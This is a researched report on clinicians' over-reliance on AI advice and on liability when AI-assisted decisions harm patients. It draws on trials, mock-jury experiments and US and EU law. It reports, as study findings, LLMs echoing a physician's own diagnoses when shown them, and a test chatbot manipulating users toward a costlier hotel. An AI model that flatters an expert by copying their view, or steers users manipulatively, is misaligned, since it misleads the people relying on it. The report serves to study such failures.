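The study's closest test of whether AI advice made answers worse was in the AI-second group, where physicians answered before and after seeing the advice. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 fell by one point out of four, and the other fell by two. Some physicians may have given up a right answer because of the AI, although small inconsistencies in grading could also explain a one-point drop. The 75% for usual references comes from the same group's first answers, so part of the group's improvement may come from looking at the case a second time.

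Physicians who decided before consulting the AI took only slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for those who consulted it first. This 57-second difference could be chance. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

Patients may also prefer doctors to form an opinion before looking at the AI's. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people who read about imaginary consultations were averse to doctors using AI for diagnosis, except when the doctor formed an opinion first.

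### When the AI copies the expert

Everett's team tried to keep the AI's second opinion independent by instructing it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the case and the answer arrived in the same message. In 29 sampled cases where the physician went first, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 sampled cases where the AI had not seen the physician's answer. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

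A physician in the AI-second group could therefore be reassured by an AI that was only repeating the physician's own view. Lopez and colleagues measured this effect in a follow-up with 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight LLMs. When a clinician's list of diagnoses left out the right one, the AI's list was on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and almost zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An expert's list that included the right diagnosis raised the likelihood by 20.4 points, but the AI may have just copied the diagnosis from that list.

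Telling the AI that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to bad input in the three models tested. A more reliable check is to give the AI only the case, save its answer, and then compare that answer with the clinician's. Lopez and colleagues did this to find out what each model would answer on its own.

The CORA experiment gives an idea of what such a comparison could catch, because CORA's answers did not depend on the physicians'. By Chanda and colleagues' counts, only the physician or only CORA was right in 219 decisions, and both were wrong in another 44, perhaps sometimes with different answers. A hospital that sent every disagreement to another physician would review between 30% and 36% of decisions, including all 48 in which the physician had been right and CORA wrong. The only errors left unreviewed would be those in which both had chosen the same wrong answer, at most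 6% of decisions.

That is a good result for reviewing about a third of cases, but the disagreements still have to be resolved. The reviewing physician should form an opinion before seeing either answer.

### Warnings about a particular answer

A warning can direct attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al.) tested this in a trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors.

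One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light with a percentage for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

| Light | Average confidence of the three LLMs |
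|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of such a loss. That estimate is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The same physicians saw both the reminder and the light, so it is also unclear which one helped.

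The trial's summary reports one average for all six cases, with no separate result for those where the light was wrong. A wrong light could do more damage than no light. A green light on wrong advice gives a physician a reason to stop checking, and a red light on right advice may persuade them to reject it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of wearable fact-checkers in which faulty warnings led people away from accurate information.

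The thresholds make a false green unlikely, because all three LLMs must be completely confident. False reds would be more common. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the LLMs' average confidence in a recommendation is 85%, the light turns red even though the recommendation is probably right. A physician should therefore check a recommendation that gets a red light rather than reject it automatically.

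The light may also work less well on real errors. The researchers planted the errors, so the LLMs were judging mistakes they might never make. In practice, GPT-5.1 would be rating ChatGPT-5.1's own mistakes, and the other two LLMs might make some of the same ones. A hospital should test such a light on real errors before relying on it.

Warnings have also changed people's decisions outside medicine. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 members of the public plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance by steering them towards a more expensive, lower-rated hotel. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. When a separate AI system warned them as the manipulation happened, they followed 53.7%.

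Participants did not report noticing more manipulation, and 80% never flagged any. So a warning may help people resist bad advice even if they can't say what is wrong with it. But the participants were not experts, their choices had no real consequences, and steering someone towards a hotel is different from getting a diagnosis wrong.

General warnings have worked less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which warnings that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" failed. It also reports that preparing people to distrust AI as a source lowered their general trust but did not reduce how much false AI content influenced their reasoning. This makes sense because a general warning doesn't tell people which answers are wrong.

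Even specific warnings can become less effective when repeated. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research showing that people stop noticing repeated warnings, although changing how the warnings look slows this down. People also ignore warnings more often when they interrupt a task. A hospital should therefore show few warnings and show them during natural pauses in work.

### Displaying the AI's confidence

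The simplest warning is the AI's own estimate of how likely its advice is to be right. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying this estimate has not helped on average.

One possible reason is that a confidence figure can be accurate without showing which answers are wrong. An AI system that is right 90% of the time could correctly display "90%" beside every answer. To help people find the wrong answers, the figure has to be lower when the AI is wrong.

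The expert also needs to know how often they are right on the same kind of case. If the AI is right 70% of the time when it displays 70% confidence, an expert who is right on half of such cases should usually defer to it, and one who is right on 90% usually should not. Few experts know their own accuracy that precisely.

Asking several LLMs may give a better signal than asking one, but it takes more computation and time. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which clinical systems made of several AI agents were only moderately more accurate than a single LLM, while processing more than ten times as much text and taking more than twice as long. The paper also warns that pressure to reach a consensus can suppress a correct minority view.

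Averaging the confidence of several LLMs can also hide disagreement among them. If two are 100% confident in a recommendation and the third is only 40% confident, the average is 80%, the same as if all three were 80% confident. A physician would learn more from seeing that one model's confidence was much lower, and why.

### Forcing people to think

Another approach makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. The software might hold back the AI's answer until the person commits to their own, or ask them to consider why the AI could be wrong. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

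The best-known test of forcing designs is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which had 199 participants. Three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital can require staff to use an unpopular design, but they may look for ways around it, such as typing anything into a required field to make the AI's answer appear.

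Newer results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the chatbot experiment, participants who had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, while those who only saw the warning followed 53.7%. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that writing a response helped.

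*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, meant to make people work out the rest themselves. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

Explanations barely helped in the medical experiments, probably because the answers there were harder to check than a proposed path. Anyone can add up the distances along a path, which is much quicker than finding the shortest one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. Displaying a lab result beside the AI's claim about it makes the claim that easy to check, but a heatmap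 on an X-ray does not.

A check should do more than make the expert work harder. Before adding a pause or a box to fill in, a hospital or law firm should ask whether the expert will have anything useful to look at then.

### Training and feedback

Training alone did not fully protect the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* from wrong advice. They had learned how to evaluate an LLM's output, but flawed recommendations still lowered their scores considerably. The training may have reduced the harm somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

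Most courses explain in general terms how AI fails. Practice on cases, with the right answer revealed after each one, could teach people when a particular system fails, but researchers have rarely tried it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that only 10 gave participants the right answers as they went along. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice beforehand.

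The table shows g, where a positive figure again means that people with AI did better than either alone:

| Studies | No feedback on outcomes | Feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which probably contain the true effect. Explanations were associated with worse results when people never learned whether the AI had been right, and perhaps with better results when they did. This difference is plausible because feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation go with wrong answers.

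The evidence is tentative. None of the 10 studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the tasks with and without it may have differed in other ways. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies. But here too, people might just have learned to follow a strong AI system more often.

Feedback did not help the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, however. They saw whether patients recovered and still believed the AI's false labels. This may be because patients can recover without treatment, so a single recovery is weak evidence that the treatment worked. Many other experiments give clearer feedback by showing participants the right answer. Berger and colleagues likewise expect feedback to help less when it is late or unreliable.

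In most high-stakes work, feedback on decisions is delayed and sometimes never arrives. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and may never learn about a cancer that another hospital finds two years later. To give staff faster feedback, hospitals could build practice sets from old cases with known outcomes, including some that their own AI system got wrong. These sets would be easy to reuse, so staff could repeat the exercise after each software update. Nobody has yet shown that this reduces over-reliance on AI in real clinics.

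### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth doing if:

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check catches it × harm avoided > cost of checking

The cost includes the expert's time and the harm done when the check leads them to reject right advice. That second part is:

chance the advice is right × chance the check rejects it × harm from losing it

The table below applies the rule to a dose of a blood thinner and to an AI-drafted note of a routine visit. All the numbers are invented, including the cost of an expert's time, $2 a minute.

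| | Drug dose | Whole note | Only the drugs and diagnoses in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance the check catches it | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Average harm avoided per error caught | $5,000 | $64 | $300 |
| **Expected benefit** | **$40.00** | **$3.84** | **$3.60** |
| Time | $6.00 | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Harm from rejecting right advice | $3.96 | $0.18 | $0.20 |
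| **Expected cost** | **$9.96** | **$10.18** | **$2.20** |

Checking the dose is worth four times its cost. The note is ten times as likely to contain an error, but most of its errors are trivial, so checking all of it isn't worth the cost. Checking only its drugs and diagnoses takes one minute and provides nearly all of the benefit of a full check at about a fifth of the cost.

The $3.96 figure is based on the assumptions that the person checking rejects 2% of correct doses and that each such mistake does $200 of harm. Chanda's physicians finished with a wrong answer in about 10% of the decisions in which CORA was right (67 of 644). At that rate, checking the dose would cost about $26 and still be worthwhile. At 20%, it would cost about $46 and do more harm than good. A campaign that makes staff more suspicious of AI can therefore do harm overall, even if they catch more errors.

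A check's benefit should include only errors that nobody else would have caught. If a pharmacist would later catch half of the wrong doses that the doctor's check catches, the benefit of the doctor's check falls from $40 to $20.

The rule can settle a decision even when the harm is hard to value. If there is even a 1% chance that a proposed military target is now a school, a two-hour check is worthwhile at any reasonable value for the lives at risk. The number of analysts limits how many checks can be done, so commanders who want to check every target properly may have to approve fewer targets.

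### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

As AI advice improves, each check is more likely to find nothing, which makes it harder for the checker to stay alert. A doctor who checks 50 doses a day will see a wrong one about every two days if 1% are wrong, but only about once every 20 working days if 0.1% are.

Doubts also become less reliable. Suppose the check still catches 80% of wrong doses and rejects 2% of right ones:

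| Among 10,000 doses | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong doses caught | 80 | 8 |
| Right doses rejected | 198 | 200 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 29% | 4% |

With the better system, a doctor who rejects a dose is mistaken 96% of the time. Colleagues will notice, and the doctor may reasonably conclude that the AI is nearly always right and stop objecting. The expected benefit of each check has also fallen from $40 to $4, so checking every dose is no longer worth the cost, which is still about $10 per check.

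Radiologists in the mammogram experiment may have become less careful after only ten correct suggestions. Every radiologist saw those ten first, so the experiment can't measure how much they contributed to later mistakes.

Patients can still be better off with the more accurate system. If 1% of doses are wrong and doctors catch 80% of them, 20 wrong doses in 10,000 get through. If 0.1% are wrong and doctors have become so inattentive that they catch only 20%, 8 get through, even though each error is four times as likely to reach a patient.

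A hospital can make checking worthwhile again by checking only the cases where errors are most likely. Suppose 8 of the 10 wrong doses are among 1,000 prescriptions for patients with kidney disease. In that group, 0.8% of doses are wrong and each check has an expected benefit of $32. Doctors would do a tenth as many checks, and each check would be almost as likely to find an error as it was with the old system.

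Hospitals could also plant occasional errors in the advice, as airport security does when it projects fake weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. This would give staff a reason to keep checking the advice and show managers what share of the errors staff catch. The software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone could act on it, since staff who missed a planted overdose could give it to a patient.

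## Who is legally responsible when a decision made with AI causes harm?

The professional who made the decision is usually the easiest person to sue, and their employer or insurer often pays. Claims against an AI system's developer are harder to prove, and courts have decided very few. In experiments, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI system had caught it, so rejecting advice can carry more legal risk than following it. US doctors want lawmakers to move more of the cost to developers and hospitals. From 9 December 2026, an EU law will make it easier for injured people to claim against developers.

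### One missed brain bleed and three possible defendants

Researchers who study mock juries use the case of a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. Doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, but it could be disastrous if the brain is bleeding. A radiologist reads the CT scan with the help of AI and reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

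The most obvious claim is that the radiologist was negligent. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), patients in both the United States and Germany must prove that the professional owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. A radiologist breaches that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done. Competent radiologists miss some bleeds, so missing one is not automatically negligent.

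That distinction is hard to explain to a jury. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, they struggle to excuse a trained specialist for missing it.

Causation can be even harder to prove. Suppose that 90 of every 100 such patients who receive the drug end up with brain damage, and that 60 of them would have had it without the drug. The chance that the error caused any one patient's injury is one in three. Courts generally require proof that the error more likely than not caused the injury, so an injured patient could lose the case even if the radiologist was plainly careless. Some US states allow partial compensation for the lost chance of a better outcome.

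The patient can also sue the hospital. An employer must normally pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Many US radiologists work for a separate practice, which complicates suing the hospital on this basis. But a hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by ignoring reports that its software misses bleeds or by giving radiologists too little time to read each scan.

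The claim against the developer is usually for product liability. The patient must show that a defect in the software's design or warnings caused the injury. One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, because every detection system misses some. Better evidence would be that the developer could feasibly have built a safer version, or knew that the software missed small bleeds and did not warn its customers.

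US developers have further defences. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, and strict product liability covers neither. A maker of medical products can also generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, gives devices strong protection against state injury claims. Most AI devices lack that protection because they reached the market through a lighter review, in which the maker shows that a device is similar to an existing one.

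Which claim is strongest depends on what the AI did:

| What happened | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed it | Strong claim if a competent radiologist would have seen it | Pays if it employs the radiologist | Weak claim, because the software worked |
| The AI missed the bleed and so did the radiologist | Possible claim, because the radiologist still had to read the scan | Pays if it employs the radiologist, and may be at fault if it knew of similar misses | Possible claim if the patient can prove a defect |
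| The AI flagged the bleed but the alert never appeared | Same as if there had been no AI | At fault if its staff set up the system carelessly | Possible claim if the software caused the failure |

To tell these versions apart, the patient's lawyers need a record of what the AI displayed. Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. Such a record would help the patient in the first version and might help the radiologist in the second. Even with the record, it may be unclear why the AI was wrong. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* says that opaque systems make it hard to determine what caused an error, and therefore whether the fault lies with the radiologist who relied on the software or the developer who tested it.

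A patient might also complain that nobody told them about the AI. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a 2026 student article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that doctors should have to disclose AI's role when it meaningfully shapes a diagnosis, just as courts already care whether a trainee or a substitute surgeon took part. The proposed rule would help an injured patient only if they could show that knowing about the AI would have changed their decision.

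### The Alabama heart-screening case

In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a wrongful-death case involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Patients do not normally sign such agreements, so this one presumably mattered as evidence of who was responsible for the medical decision, rather than as a patient's promise not to sue.

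This reasoning could protect almost any developer of a decision support system, since all such systems leave the decision to the expert. It is most convincing when the doctor had the information and time to notice the mistake, and much weaker when the doctor could not have known that the software had, for example, dropped a test result. The ruling binds only courts in Alabama.

Judges elsewhere have been more willing to let claims against AI companies proceed. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a family to bring product liability claims over a companion chatbot, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are starting to hold AI companies responsible for how their systems behave.

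Courts have issued few rulings on medical AI so far. The two Texas suits over the TruDi surgical system could lead to more, but the patients would first have to show that the AI contributed to their strokes. The 2020 review *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* found courts reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable, but it is too old to show how courts would decide now.

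Delays like this are normal for a new technology, although they used to be longer. In data that Berlin collected from Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years and the first over MRI after four.

### Contract terms that shift the loss

A contract between a hospital and a developer does not normally stop a patient from suing either of them, but it can determine who ends up paying.

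Suppose a jury awards the patient with the brain bleed $4 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the radiologist, 10% to the hospital and 30% to the developer. If the hospital employs the radiologist, it owes $2.8 million and the developer owes $1.2 million. But many contracts contain an indemnification clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. If the hospital has promised to cover the developer's losses, it must also reimburse the developer's $1.2 million, which brings its total to $4 million.

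A cap on liability has a similar effect. If the hospital paid the patient $4 million for an error caused entirely by the software, a clause limiting the developer's liability to one year's fees of $100,000 would leave the hospital with $3.9 million of the loss.

Other terms describe the product as a source of information and require the user to verify every output. A developer can easily add such a clause, and can then argue in court that any harm came from the user's failure to check. But staff can't comply with the clause if their hospital's schedule leaves 90 seconds for a check that takes ten minutes.

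These terms also affect safety, because a developer that bears none of the cost of its errors has less reason to spend money preventing them, and a hospital usually can't fix the software itself. A hospital with enough bargaining power can ask the developer to cover losses from software defects, while the hospital takes responsibility for how its own staff use the software.

### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with AI

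Because there have been so few real verdicts, the best evidence about juries comes from experiments. In one, published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues recruited 1,334 US adults aged 18 to 89, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Participants answered a single question about a radiologist who was being sued: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering no meant siding with the patient.

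The experiment used two cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality on a scan, a brain bleed in one and lung cancer in the other. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One condition did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used AI, which had either found the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants were told how often the AI made errors.

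*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when a radiologist missed something the AI had found, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein warned that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

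The participants may have reasoned that if software could find the bleed, a competent radiologist should have found it too. This is partly sensible, because a flag is a reason to look again, and a radiologist who ignores one misses a chance to catch the mistake. But participants may also have assumed that AI flags are nearly always right.

A smaller share of jurors sided with the patient when they knew the AI's error rate. To see why it could matter, suppose that 50 of 1,000 emergency scans show a bleed. The AI flags 45 of those and, wrongly, 95 of the other 950. Of its 140 flags, 95 (68%) are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right. A juror who hears only about the one flag that was correct can't know this. Still, negligence depends on how carefully the radiologist looked at this scan, which the error rate doesn't show.

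Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about the brain bleed. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the bleed correctly and the radiologist reported no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the result.

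| Workflow | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| One reading, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Two readings, the first without AI | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33, calculated from the counts). The experiment does not show whether participants were impressed by the second reading or by the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

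The patient suffered the same injury in both versions. A second reading may prevent some errors in practice, but this experiment shows only that it legally protects the radiologist when an error still occurs. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that two readings take longer, and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, jurors in real trials hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case with one another. A patient may also sue the hospital and the developer, whereas Bernstein's participants judged only the radiologist. The percentages in these experiments are therefore poor predictions of verdicts. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy because the researchers assigned participants to conditions at random.

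### Is it negligent to reject an AI recommendation?

Many medical decisions are a choice between two defensible treatments, unlike a missed bleed, where everyone can see the right answer afterwards. Tacconelli and colleagues tested one such choice in the United States and in Germany, where judges rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

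| Doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Followed advice to give a nonstandard dose | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

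In all three groups, doctors who rejected standard advice were rated lowest. Doctors who followed nonstandard advice were rated about the same as those who rejected it. The US results match those of an earlier US experiment from March 2020, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

A doctor who rejected standard advice also gave an unusual dose, so the low score reflects both choices. Their effects can be separated by comparing doctors who gave the same dose. US adults scored doctors 0.42 points higher for agreeing with the AI than for contradicting it, whichever dose they gave. They scored the standard dose 0.29 points higher than the nonstandard one, whether or not the doctor agreed with the AI. To these potential jurors, agreement with the AI was at least as good a defence as agreement with ordinary medical practice. German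 adults gave more weight to ordinary practice.

The average rating was above the midpoint of 4 in every version, so participants judged this doctor much less harshly than Bernstein's participants judged the radiologist. This may be because an unusual dose can seem like a matter of judgment rather than a plain mistake like a missed bleed. The study used only one written case, and the researchers excluded almost half of the US participants for failing attention checks or not finishing.

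These experiments suggest that a doctor takes a legal risk by disagreeing with an AI system that recommends the standard treatment, even when the doctor has good reason to think it wrong for this patient. Legal scholars had worried about the opposite problem, that the law would stop doctors from following AI when it recommends something unusual. Bernstein is also concerned about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves from lawsuits.

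### What US doctors want lawmakers to do

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for liability when doctors use AI. It assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Doctors, in the AMA's view, should not have to be the last barrier between AI and patient harm, because they have little control over how companies develop the tools and how hospitals deploy them. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

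In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants manufacturers and vendors held responsible, along with hospitals or insurers that require physicians to use a particular product. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

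Whom the shield protects would depend on what "as intended" means. If the instructions for the brain bleed software tell radiologists to read every scan in full, the shield would not cover a radiologist who skims a scan because the AI found nothing. If the instructions tell users to verify every result, nearly any error that reaches a patient is a failure to verify, and the shield would protect almost nobody. A developer could deliberately write instructions that have this effect. A workable law would have to define what checks a doctor can reasonably do in the time available.

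The shield could also hurt patients, because it would remove the defendant who is easiest to sue and leave them with a product claim, which is expensive and hard to prove. Compulsory insurance would ensure that a developer can pay, but the patient would still have to prove a defect. The proposal would be fairer to patients if it also made developers disclose their records or made a defect easier to prove.

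Hospitals also generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how well their systems perform, because hospitals often cannot see how the systems work. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. Both positions concern regulation more than lawsuits, but weaker monitoring would also make it harder for patients to prove a claim, because monitoring produces the evidence they need.

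### US rules on reviewing the basis of advice

Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device at all, so the FDA does not review it. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information about a patient or with other medical information, such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or gives them recommendations.
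- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The brain bleed software fails the first condition because it analyses a scan, so the FDA regulates it. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug could qualify if it shows the doctor why it chose that drug. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

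Bettelheim reports that the FDA is now considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Such a framework would not cover all AI in healthcare, because the agency oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a device.

The fourth condition is based on the assumption that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation can judge it. The experimental support for this is mixed. Physicians could read the passages that CORA cited, yet they abandoned about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. A better test would be whether doctors who see the reasons reject more of the wrong recommendations, and a developer could measure this before selling the product.

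A developer that shows its sources can avoid FDA review and can later argue in court that the doctor had everything needed to spot the AI's mistake. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy calling for decision support tools that give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". If tools improve in this way, doctors will make better decisions but will find it harder to argue that they could not have known the advice was wrong.

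### EU rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Brain bleed software would normally count as high-risk because it needs an outside safety assessment under EU medical device law.

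These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as some uses in courts, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Act excludes military systems.

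The requirement for authority and support could matter most in a lawsuit. A hospital that tells radiologists to check the AI but gives them no time to do so would struggle to show that it provided the necessary support. A patient could use that failure as evidence of negligence, although national law determines how much weight it carries. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

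### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

Several provisions would favor the patient with the brain bleed. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant records. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

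A mistake by the radiologist also does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, though the developer can seek a contribution from the radiologist or hospital afterwards. The developer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, so a licence like the one in Alabama would not protect it by itself. Instructions and warnings would still affect how much safety people are entitled to expect.

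The benefit will arrive gradually because the old rules still apply to software that was on the market before the deadline. An injury in 2028 could fall under either set of rules, depending on the product. A substantial modification can make an old product count as a new one, and developers and patients will probably argue about which updates qualify. The directive also still requires a defect, so a patient has no claim under it if the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it.

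### Does blame fall on the person with the least control?

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, these workers absorb the blame when the system fails, although they had only limited control over it, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots, suddenly in manual control, reacted wrongly. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them poorly prepared.

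The claim is that the person had little control and received most of the blame. The evidence that they received most of the blame is fairly good. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to a perception that the operator controls how the technology is used. The Alabama ruling and vendors' contracts also shift responsibility towards the user.

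The person blamed for a harmful decision often did have control over it. The radiologist in Bernstein's study could see both the scan and a correct AI warning, and had the final say. Blaming the radiologist may be harsh, but it does not shift blame for a machine's failure onto a human, because the AI was right. Participants blamed the radiologist less when the AI had also missed the abnormality, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple version of Elish's claim that humans take the blame for machines' failures. The lawyers whom courts sanctioned for fake citations also had control, since they could have checked the cases they cited.

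Elish's description fits better when the doctor can't detect the failure. Bettelheim describes triage errors, in which an AI system misjudges a case's severity without the attending doctor's knowledge. If the software puts a patient with a brain bleed at the bottom of the reading list, a radiologist who opens the scan two hours later has had no chance to prevent the delay. A jury that blamed the radiologist would be making the mistake Elish describes. Doctors are in a similar position when their employers require them to use a tool and decide how much time they have to check it.

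Crashes involving automated driving have had different legal outcomes for the companies. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But in 2025 a Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot software, assigning a third to Tesla even though the driver had taken his eyes off the road.

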